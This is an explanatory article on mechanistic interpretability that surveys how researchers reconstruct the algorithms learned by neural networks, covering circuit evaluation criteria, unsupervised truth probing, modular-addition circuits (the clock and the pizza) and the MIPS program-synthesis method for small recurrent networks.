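# Reconstructing the algorithm a neural network has learned from its weights and activations, without an answer key

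## What it means to recover a learned algorithm without an answer key

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network consists of successive layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After training, the weights are the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the neurons produce on a particular input, and researchers usually treat a layer's activations as one vector.

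Training adjusts a network's weights little by little until its outputs score well on a large set of examples. Developers design this process, but nobody writes down the computation it produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trained parameters as implementing a neural algorithm, a series of steps from input to output, with different parts of the network responsible for different steps. A reconstruction is a description of that algorithm, or of the representations it works on, derived from the weights and activations. It would be easy to check against a ground truth, meaning a correct description that someone knows independently of the method under test, but ordinary trained networks don't have one.

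### Why outputs do not settle the matter

A machine that takes a whole number from 0 to 9 and returns its square could look up the answer in a table of ten, multiply the number by itself, or add consecutive odd numbers (1 + 3 + 5 gives the square of 3). All three procedures give the same answers for every input the machine accepts, so testing it from outside can't show which one it uses. The difference appears when someone opens the machine and damages it. Changing the stored answer for 7 would make the lookup table wrong only for 7, whereas damaging a multiplier would probably make many answers wrong.

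Trained networks show the same ambiguity. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) examines small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so the finished picture shows everything the network does. One network draws a skull and represents its left-right symmetry internally. Networks trained conventionally to draw the skull usually have two separate, entangled pathways for its two sides, and small changes to the weights expose the difference. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most current learning algorithms probably produce the messier representations, because tidy ones are rare among all those that solve a given problem. If that is right, the neatest explanation of a network's behaviour is often wrong about how the network works internally.

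### Supervised and unsupervised methods

One way to study a network is to choose a concept in advance and test whether the network's activations carry information about it. A researcher interested in grammatical tense can label a few thousand sentences as past or present, record the activations for each, and train a small classifier, or probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about tense, though the network may not use it. The probe cannot reveal other concepts because it is trained only on tense labels.

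Sharkey and colleagues call this concept-based interpretability and contrast it with reverse engineering, which breaks the network into parts, proposes a role for each, and tests the proposals. They favour reverse engineering because, they argue, networks often solve problems in ways people would not think to label. For instance, image models may recognise an elephant more by the texture of its hide than by its shape.

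Unsupervised methods work without labels, so they have to identify both the parts and their meaning. In practice, a person often supplies the meaning at the end. Sparse autoencoders, for example, rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ba (2025) points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that a human then names these components, and asks whether they are the ground-truth components.

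### Features, superposition, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this word is a name". Researchers usually treat it as a direction in activation space, with the feature more strongly present the further the activation vector extends in that direction. Single neurons are less suitable as features because many of them respond to several unrelated things.

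A likely reason is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. The standard toy model, in the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), squeezes a list of features $f$ into a shorter vector and then tries to restore it:

$$x = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}x + b)$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that a network can represent five features in two dimensions by arranging their directions in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions of unit length lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the two features further away. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the others. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each pushes the other's reading below the threshold, and the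 feature between them shows up falsely at 0.31. The arrangement therefore works only if features are sparse, that is, seldom active at the same time. When they are, the algorithm to be reconstructed may have more variables than the network has neurons.

A list of features does not explain how one feature leads to another. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers think is responsible for a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a mechanism need not take the form of a circuit; researchers in the 1990s had already modelled recurrent networks as finite-state automata.

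Claims about circuits rest mostly on ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the computation to see whether the output changes. Zero ablation sets that part's output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a reference set of inputs, and resampling replaces it with its value on a different input. The choice of method can reverse the conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling gave opposite results for the same neurons.

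### Four standards for a reconstruction

Much of the vocabulary for judging circuits comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". The circuit it describes has 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. Together they find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The paper measures performance by how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one, a difference that averages 3.56 in the intact model.

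Faithfulness is the degree to which a reconstruction matches the network's internal computation as well as its outputs. The formula $n \times n$ is not a faithful account of a machine that holds ten stored squares. Wang and colleagues use a narrower test, which measures how well the circuit performs the task when mean ablation has silenced the other heads. Their circuit kept 87% of the original gap. That is good evidence that the right heads are in the circuit, and weaker evidence that each head does what its name suggests. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) argues that many circuits from earlier methods do poorly even on this narrower test of performing their task in isolation.

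Completeness is the degree to which a reconstruction accounts for everything that affects the behaviour, on a stated set of inputs. Wang and colleagues illustrate a failure with a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers yes if either does. An account of only one of them reproduces every output and misses half of the machinery. Their remedy is to remove the same set of parts $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and to compare the scores $F$:

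$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

In the example, removing the known circuit leaves an empty reconstruction and a model that still works, so the difference is large. Something similar happened in GPT-2, where knocking out all the heads that copy the correct name to the output lowered the score by only 5% because backup heads copied it instead. The full circuit includes those backups, and it passed when Wang and colleagues chose $K$ at random or by type of head. But a greedy search for damaging sets found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original gap. Checking every subset was impractical, since even 26 heads have about 67 million.

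An account is minimal if it contains nothing that could be removed without loss. An account of the squaring machine is not minimal if it includes a step that checks whether the number is prime and then ignores the answer. When a model has two parallel circuits, no single part seems necessary while its counterpart in the other circuit still runs, so one has to disable the counterpart before testing the part. In a test of this kind, removing any part of the GPT-2 circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the original gap.

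These standards can conflict. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin on the task, and that the final set grew to 189 heads. That larger circuit alone did better than the intact model. The paper counts it as complete within the layers that contain the mechanism, but its performance still doesn't match the model's, and a circuit of 189 heads is hard to explain briefly.

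A learned algorithm is identifiable if only one reconstruction, apart from trivial relabelling, meets the stated criteria. If the only criterion is "returns the right square for each digit", then a lookup table, multiplication and a sum of odd numbers all pass, so the algorithm is not identifiable. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. By their definition, two explanations conflict if they serve the same purpose and simplify in the same way but involve different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. In networks small enough to enumerate every candidate, they found many conflicting explanations that met the usual criteria perfectly. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports a similar problem in pretrained language models, where alternative groups of neurons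 were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

How much this matters is debatable. Méloux and colleagues allow for a pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to support prediction or control. That seems reasonable if the goal is to edit a model's behaviour on familiar inputs, but less so if the goal is to know what the model will do on unfamiliar ones, where rival explanations may imply different behaviour.

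### When different weights are the same network

Some differences between networks really are trivial. Swap two hidden neurons, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, and the network computes exactly the same function. A layer of ten neurons therefore has 10!, or 3,628,800, equivalent orderings. ReLU adds a continuous freedom, which *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes out for a neuron with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $a$:

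$$(w, b, a) \mapsto (\alpha w, \alpha b, a/\alpha), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

A ReLU neuron with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 contributes the same as one with weights 4 and 1.5. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that reordering neurons works for any activation function, while this rescaling fails for functions such as sigmoid and tanh.

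Reordering the neurons in a layer of a ReLU network, or rescaling their weights in a compensating way, leaves the network's function unchanged. The size of a single weight or a neuron's position in the layer therefore has no meaning alone, and an interpretation of the weights should not depend on either. Whether this removes all the ambiguity depends on the network. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that in some architectures a substantial region of the possible weight settings has no further symmetries, although other settings may have many. Under certain conditions, one can recover a network's weights, up to order and scale, from the function it computes. But even with a complete list of weights, one still has to work out what algorithm they implement.

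### A small case: looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out from activations alone whether a language model represents a statement as true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and forms two texts, $x^{+}$ ending in "Yes" and $x^{-}$ ending in "No". It records the activations for each and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" texts and of all the "No" texts from their own group, so that the final word does not dominate. A linear probe then turns each activation vector into a probability $p$ that the text is true. Training minimises this loss over many questions:

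$$\left[p(x^{+}) - (1 - p(x^{-}))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^{+}), p(x^{-})\}^2$$

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term rules out the trivial solution of assigning 0.5 to every statement. Neither term depends on whether the statement is actually true. Burns and colleagues assumed that few features in a language model other than truth would be consistent in this way.

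Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When a misleading prompt cut one model's direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, CCS stayed above 80%. However, the CCS loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true", so for the evaluation Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave higher accuracy.

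Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) replied in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not single out truth, because a probe can minimise it by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the question contains the letter "m", and the reverse when it does not. The two probabilities would always sum to one and the smaller would always be zero, so the loss would be at its minimum. They also proved that any probe can be turned into a classifier for an arbitrary property, without changing a symmetrised version of the loss, by replacing both probabilities with one minus themselves on each question where the classifier should answer differently.

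Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems prove such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Their experiments address that gap. They appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to movie reviews and ran CCS and two other unsupervised methods on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the texts by the random word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion, although Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word and the final word matched. A probe trained with labels still worked well in all these experiments, so the sentiment could still be recovered from the model's activations.

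Later work has explained the problem but not solved it. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the loss term penalizing answers of 0.5 pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary most. They recast the search as an eigenproblem with an exact solution, which removed the dependence on random starting values and kept accuracy similar. The method still needs data in which one contrast stands out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) instead searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. This search did no better than guessing when the target was a private preference for poems about the sun.

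Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. On maths problems where a character endorsed one of two solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points. On political statements, nearly every method followed the speaker's leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. No technique was reliable, including some that train on easier questions with labels. The researchers could measure these failures only because they had held back the right answers, and they warn that such failures can go unnoticed without labels.

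### What can stand in for the answer key

Labels would not fully solve the problem either, since they record what people believe rather than what the network represents. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. Most often, they change one part of the network and check whether the output changes as the reconstruction predicts. Some build networks with planted algorithms, so that they know the answer from the start. Others train the same kind of network several times from different random weights and look for agreement across the runs. This helps rule out accidents of a single run, but researchers could still misread all the runs in the same way.

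Description length favours the shortest reconstruction for a given accuracy. This can lead to the wrong algorithm. For the squaring machine, it would favour $n \times n$ over a table even if the machine contains a table. Numerical prediction is harder to satisfy with an explanation that merely sounds plausible, because the reconstruction has to yield a figure, such as the network's average output over random inputs, that one can compare with a measurement. The strictest substitute for an answer key is a mathematical proof, for example that the network's accuracy cannot fall below a stated level.

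## Modular addition: one task read by hand in several ways

Adding two numbers modulo $P$ means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after division by $P$. For example, a 12-hour clock adds modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The task is useful for studying learned algorithms because the right answers are known but can be computed in several ways, and because a researcher can run every possible input when $P$ is small.

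The best-known analysis comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, with 4 attention heads followed by a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. It took inputs of the form "a b =", with both numbers between 0 and 112, and gave each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed jump is known as grokking.

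### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Choose a whole number $k$, the frequency, and let $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. The number $a$ then corresponds to the angle $w_k a$, and counting from 0 up to $P$ goes round a circle $k$ times. The network has a learned vector, or embedding, for each number, and these embeddings contain $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for a few values of $k$. Write $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ for the two angles. The attention heads and neurons combine the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ according to the identities for the sum of two angles:

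$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

The output weights then compare the summed angle with the angle $\gamma = w_k c$ of every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma$$

This expression equals $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. No step has to subtract $P$, because angles wrap around after a full turn.

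With $P = 7$ and a single frequency $k = 1$, the sum 3 + 6 should give 2. One step round the circle is about 51.4 degrees, so 3 lies at 154.3 degrees and 6 at 308.6. Their cosines are −0.90 and 0.62, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.78. The identities give a cosine of (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22 and a sine of (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97, which is the position of 2 on the circle. The final scores are 1.00 for the answer 2, 0.62 for 1 and 3, −0.22 for 0 and 4, and −0.90 for 5 and 6.

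With 113 possible answers, a single frequency gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as the right one. At $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is only one short of 113. At $k = 35$ the same answer scores −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel when added. An answer wrong by 16 still scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, but its score is negative at $k = 52$. The network adds the waves for all its frequencies, and they fully reinforce one another only at the right answer, an effect known as constructive interference.

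### How well the account fits the network

The first clue was in the weights. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the size of each wave. The embeddings had noticeable waves at only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of just five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). This regularity is unlikely to be an accident, but it does not show what the network does with the waves.

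Nanda and colleagues examined the weights from the neurons to the logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, approximated these weights with an error of under 0.55% of their overall size. Along each direction, the predicted cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$ explained between 93% and 98% of the variance (the variation across inputs) in the neurons' activations. A formula with five fitted coefficients explained 95% of the variance in the about 1.4 million logits that the network produces over all its inputs.

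The ablations support the same account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits considerably raised the loss, a measure of error that approaches zero as the network becomes surer of the right answers. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss from about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70%. Four more networks trained from different random starting weights showed the same pattern with three or four frequencies each, although the frequencies differed.

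Nanda and colleagues took the lower loss as confirmation, and it is good evidence that the five frequencies account for the network's performance. It also means that the reconstruction leaves out something in the network that makes its answers slightly worse. Their account of the neurons is also incomplete. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the activation. Substituting the formulas for those neurons raised the loss by only 3%, but the test left the other 79 neurons unchanged, so it provides no evidence about what they compute.

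The multiplication in the identities is also only partly explained. An attention head can multiply because it scales the information it moves by a weight that depends on the input. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that do this, at frequencies 35 and 52, while the other two heads mostly amplify the embeddings. The products at the remaining three frequencies presumably arise in the ReLU neurons, but Nanda and colleagues did not explain how.

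Nanda and colleagues also removed the five frequencies from copies of the network saved during training and measured the loss on the training pairs. This should do little harm to a copy that had only memorised its answers. The harm began to grow after about 1,400 passes through the data, some 8,000 passes before accuracy on new pairs jumped, so the algorithm had formed gradually while test scores stayed the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls grokking the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measure most completely, but notes that they derive it from the finished mechanism and apply it to earlier copies, so it could not have predicted the jump.

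### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the clock and asked whether other networks use it. They worked modulo 59 and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with a version whose attention was constant. Constant attention gives both inputs the same weight whatever they are, so it can add their embeddings but not multiply them. Both networks reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles.

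According to Zhong and colleagues, the constant-attention network averages the two embeddings. The average is the midpoint between two points on the circle:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or exactly opposite when the factor in front is negative. Doubling its angle therefore gives the right answer in both cases. ReLU neurons can do the doubling without multiplying anything, since two of them make an absolute value, $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, which divides the disc into slices, hence the name pizza. For one frequency, the two algorithms give these logits:

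$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor brings the pizza's scores closer together when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the midpoint lies at 231.4 degrees, and twice that is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. Because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other, their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre. The right answer scores 0.22 and the next-best answers score 0.14, compared with 1.00 and 0.62 for the clock. For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, the two algorithms give identical scores. If $P$ is even and two numbers lie exactly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre and the pizza gives every answer the same score.

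Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measurements. The first is how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference $a - b$, relative to its overall variation. A low value means that the difference largely determines the logit, as in the pizza algorithm. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. The second is how similarly the logits respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The responses are identical if the network adds the embeddings, but generally differ if it multiplies them. The similarity was 99.37% for the constant-attention network and 33.36% for the ordinary one.

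They also reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to one circle at a time. On each of three circles, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. With a single circle, accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero at particular values of $a - b$, as one would expect if each pizza fails at some differences and the network needs the others to compensate. A researcher who knew only the clock algorithm could have taken its 75% for a decent but noisy fit.

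To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention set at different points between constant and ordinary. Networks closer to ordinary attention tended to use the clock. The change from pizza to clock was fairly sharp, and in wider networks it happened closer to ordinary attention. The architecture does not fully determine the algorithm, since after several tries they also found a wide network with ordinary attention that met their definition of a pizza.

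### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both procedures are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. The theorem cannot split up the problem for a prime such as 59, which has no factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar but approximate. A neuron at one frequency is active when the answer is in a group of numbers that are neighbours on that frequency's circle. Another frequency puts the numbers in a different order, so it groups the answer with different neighbours. With enough frequencies, only the right answer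 fits every group.

The proposal makes a numerical prediction. For a network that adds up $m$ waves of randomly chosen frequencies, McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where $n$ is the modulus. With $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. The networks of Nanda and colleagues had three to five. McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks over a wide range of moduli and found that the number of frequencies does grow roughly as the logarithm of $n$.

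They also found that the input to most first-layer neurons, before ReLU, is the sum of one wave in $a$ and one wave in $b$. Nanda and colleagues fitted their quadratic formulas to the neurons' activations after ReLU, so the two findings may be compatible. In networks without attention, replacing every neuron with waves of this form kept accuracy at 100%. In deeper transformers, the replacement worked only for the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in $a + b$.

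At this stage the claim was compatible with two mechanisms. McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits may differ greatly in detail, and compare them to a search algorithm that one programmer writes with a linked list and another with a queue. All five later co-wrote *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), which goes further and argues that the clock does not arise in practice and that the supposed clock networks contain pizza circuits.

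Their argument starts from the first-layer formula, $\cos(w_k a + \phi^L) + \cos(w_k b + \phi^R)$, where $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ are the phases, or shifts, of the neuron's two waves. If $\phi^L = \phi^R$ in every neuron of a given frequency, those neurons depend only on $\cos w_k a + \cos w_k b$ and $\sin w_k a + \sin w_k b$, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. If the two phases are independent, the neurons preserve both angles, which gives a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. Neither case produces the clock's single circle.

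Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In the group of neurons they examined from each network, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and both groups formed the same disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention had almost the same distribution of phases, although the small difference was statistically significant. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count the disc and torus networks as one family, because the disc is a projection of the torus.

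This is strong evidence about the first layer, and it undermines the idea that the clock's attention heads pass a completed sum of angles to the neurons. It is weaker evidence that the whole algorithm is the same. The logits of the original clock and pizza depend on $a - b$ to very different degrees, which a shared first layer alone does not explain. Part of the disagreement is also about how much detail two procedures must share to count as the same. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recalls a sharper conflict over operations more general than addition, in which two research groups gave incompatible explanations of the same model.

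### How much the analysts knew beforehand

All of these analyses relied on mathematics the researchers already knew. A Fourier transform is an obvious tool for a task that repeats every $P$ steps, and the angle identities are standard trigonometry. Nanda and colleagues report that their analysis still took significant manual effort. Prior knowledge guided the search but did not determine its result. McCracken and colleagues expected to find the Chinese Remainder Theorem in networks with a composite modulus, but changed their hypothesis when neurons whose frequencies divide the modulus behaved like the others.

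It may still have determined which networks received an explanation. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement of numbers as a robust regularity across seven earlier studies. Zhong and colleagues screened their networks for this arrangement. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy passed, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. The threshold was strict, so some of the rejected networks may use circles in part. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those for future study.

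For the networks that do use circles, hand analysis identified which frequencies matter and predicted the logits closely. The ablations are strong evidence that these networks produce their answers by adding angles in some form. The finer details are less certain, as the dispute over the clock shows. McCracken and colleagues cannot say how many neurons each frequency requires, or why adding a layer or trainable embeddings cuts the number of frequencies from about $n/2$ to a handful. They suggest that these networks may learn something significantly different that they and earlier researchers have missed.

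## Turning small recurrent networks into Python code

The analyses of modular addition took a lot of manual work by researchers who already knew the relevant trigonometry. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tries to automate the analysis with a method called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). MIPS trains a small network on an algorithmic task, extracts the algorithm and writes it as a Python program.

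MIPS works on recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one item at a time. After each item the network updates a vector called the hidden state, its only record of the items so far. If $x_i$ is the item at step $i$, $h_i$ the hidden state and $y_i$ the output, then

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are small networks without loops, and they stay the same at every step. An exact description of both would therefore explain the RNN's behaviour on sequences of any length.

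MIPS assumes that the RNN behaves like a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. For example, a machine that checks whether it has read an odd number of 1s needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches between them whenever it reads a 1. An RNN's hidden state can vary continuously, so MIPS has to work out which hidden vectors count as the same state.

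### From weights to formulas

The method first looks for the smallest network that can learn the task, because a small network leaves less to explain. At each size, it trains five networks from different random weights, and it increases the size until one of them gets every sample right in a test batch of 65,536. It then searches back down for the smallest size that still works, giving priority to fewer layers and then to smaller hidden states.

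Even the smallest network's weights usually look random, partly because the same hidden state can have many coordinate systems. One can replace $h$ with $Ah$, for any invertible matrix $A$, and adjust the weights to compensate. If $f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b$, the adjustment is

$$W \mapsto AWA^{-1}, \qquad V \mapsto AV, \qquad b \mapsto Ab$$

and the first layer of $g$ absorbs $A^{-1}$. The outputs stay the same. MIPS chooses $A$ so that most entries of $W$ become zero and each coordinate of the hidden state interacts with few others. It then simplifies $V$ and $b$ in a similar way, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Unlike a change of coordinates, rounding can alter the network's function slightly.

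These steps can make the final program much easier to read. For the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS with simplification produced a correct program that stores five numbers, moves them along one place at each step and adds them up. Without simplification, it produced a program that is also correct, but its five variables start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and mix with one another at every step, so few readers would recognise the sum.

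MIPS then runs the network on its training data and collects the hidden states. If the task involves bits, the states often form $2^b$ tight clusters, where $b$ is the number of bits. Nothing in the network labels the clusters, so MIPS tries every way of assigning bit strings to them and keeps the assignment that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways to label four clusters and 40,320 ways to label eight, but about 21 trillion ways to label sixteen.

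For tasks with larger integers, the states often lie on a lattice, a regular grid that may be stretched, slanted or shifted:

$$h_i = Lk_i + c$$

Here $k_i$ is a list of integers, and MIPS has to find $L$ and $c$. In one dimension, suppose the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps between them are multiples of 1.5, so $L = 1.5$, $c = 0.2$ and the hidden integers are 1, 2, 4 and 5. In more dimensions, MIPS applies the same idea to the areas or volumes of grid cells. The same lattice can be described with many choices of axes and origin, and these choices can make the code look odd. For example, the program for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the result.

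With the states labelled, $f$ and $g$ become lookup tables, and MIPS uses symbolic regression to find short formulas that reproduce them. A table of bits always has a formula, since one can list every combination of inputs that gives 1 and join them with "or". MIPS also tries formulas based on the number of 1s, and keeps the shortest. For integers, it fits a linear formula if one works. Otherwise it uses 100 data points to test every valid expression of up to six symbols, which can be variables, constants or operations such as addition, remainder and absolute value. If none fits, MIPS inserts a placeholder, and the resulting program runs but gives wrong answers.

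### Binary addition

An RNN can add two binary numbers by reading one bit from each at every step, starting with the least significant, and outputting one bit of the sum. The hidden state must include the carry, which is used in the next step, and the output bit, because $g$ computes the output from the hidden state alone. Michaud and colleagues found that about 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of carry and output bit.

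Four states and four possible pairs of input bits give a table of 16 transitions. MIPS reduced it to two formulas:

```python
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

The variables `c` and `d` are the input bits, `b` is the carry and `a` is the output bit. The symbol `^` means exclusive or, so `next_a` is 1 when an odd number of `b`, `c` and `d` are 1. The new carry is 1 when at least two of them are. Neither formula uses the old output bit, because it doesn't affect the rest of the sum. This is the ripple-carry method, the binary version of column addition.

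Adding 3 and 7 takes the machine through all four states, including the one it starts in, where both bits are 0:

| Step | Input bits | Carry in | Total | Output bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output bits, read from the last to the first, are 1010, which is 10 in binary.

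The clusters and the transitions between them come from the network, but the names "output" and "carry" come partly from the preference for short code. Labeling each cluster with its output bit and with whether the output and the carry differ would give a longer but equally accurate program. This ambiguity is harmless because both programs describe the same machine.

### What MIPS could and could not extract

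Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks they wrote by hand, each of which requires turning one or two lists of numbers into another list. They dropped any task on which no network reached perfect test accuracy, so the benchmark measures how often MIPS can extract an algorithm from a network that has apparently learned one. MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of the 62 tasks.

Michaud and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024. It solved 30 tasks, including 11 that MIPS did not. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, both solved 19, and neither solved the remaining 19. The two systems had very different information, however. GPT-4 Turbo was given a short example of inputs and outputs and had three attempts, whereas the RNNs were trained on batches of 4,096 samples for at least 10,000 steps. GPT-4 Turbo's results were also erratic,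 since it solved the task of summing the last seven numbers but not the last two. Michaud and colleagues say their benchmark can show that MIPS solves some tasks the language model fails, but not that MIPS is better. The result is also weak evidence about later language models.

In the journal version of the paper, Michaud and colleagues list which part of MIPS was responsible for each task. Linear regression solved 17 of its 18 tasks, most of which involve adding numbers or recalling earlier ones. The Boolean method solved 10 of 15, and the general search for integer formulas solved only 5 of 27. Michaud and colleagues did not expect MIPS to solve the remaining two tasks. MIPS is therefore quite reliable when the algorithm is linear, but weak on integer tasks that need a nonlinear algorithm.

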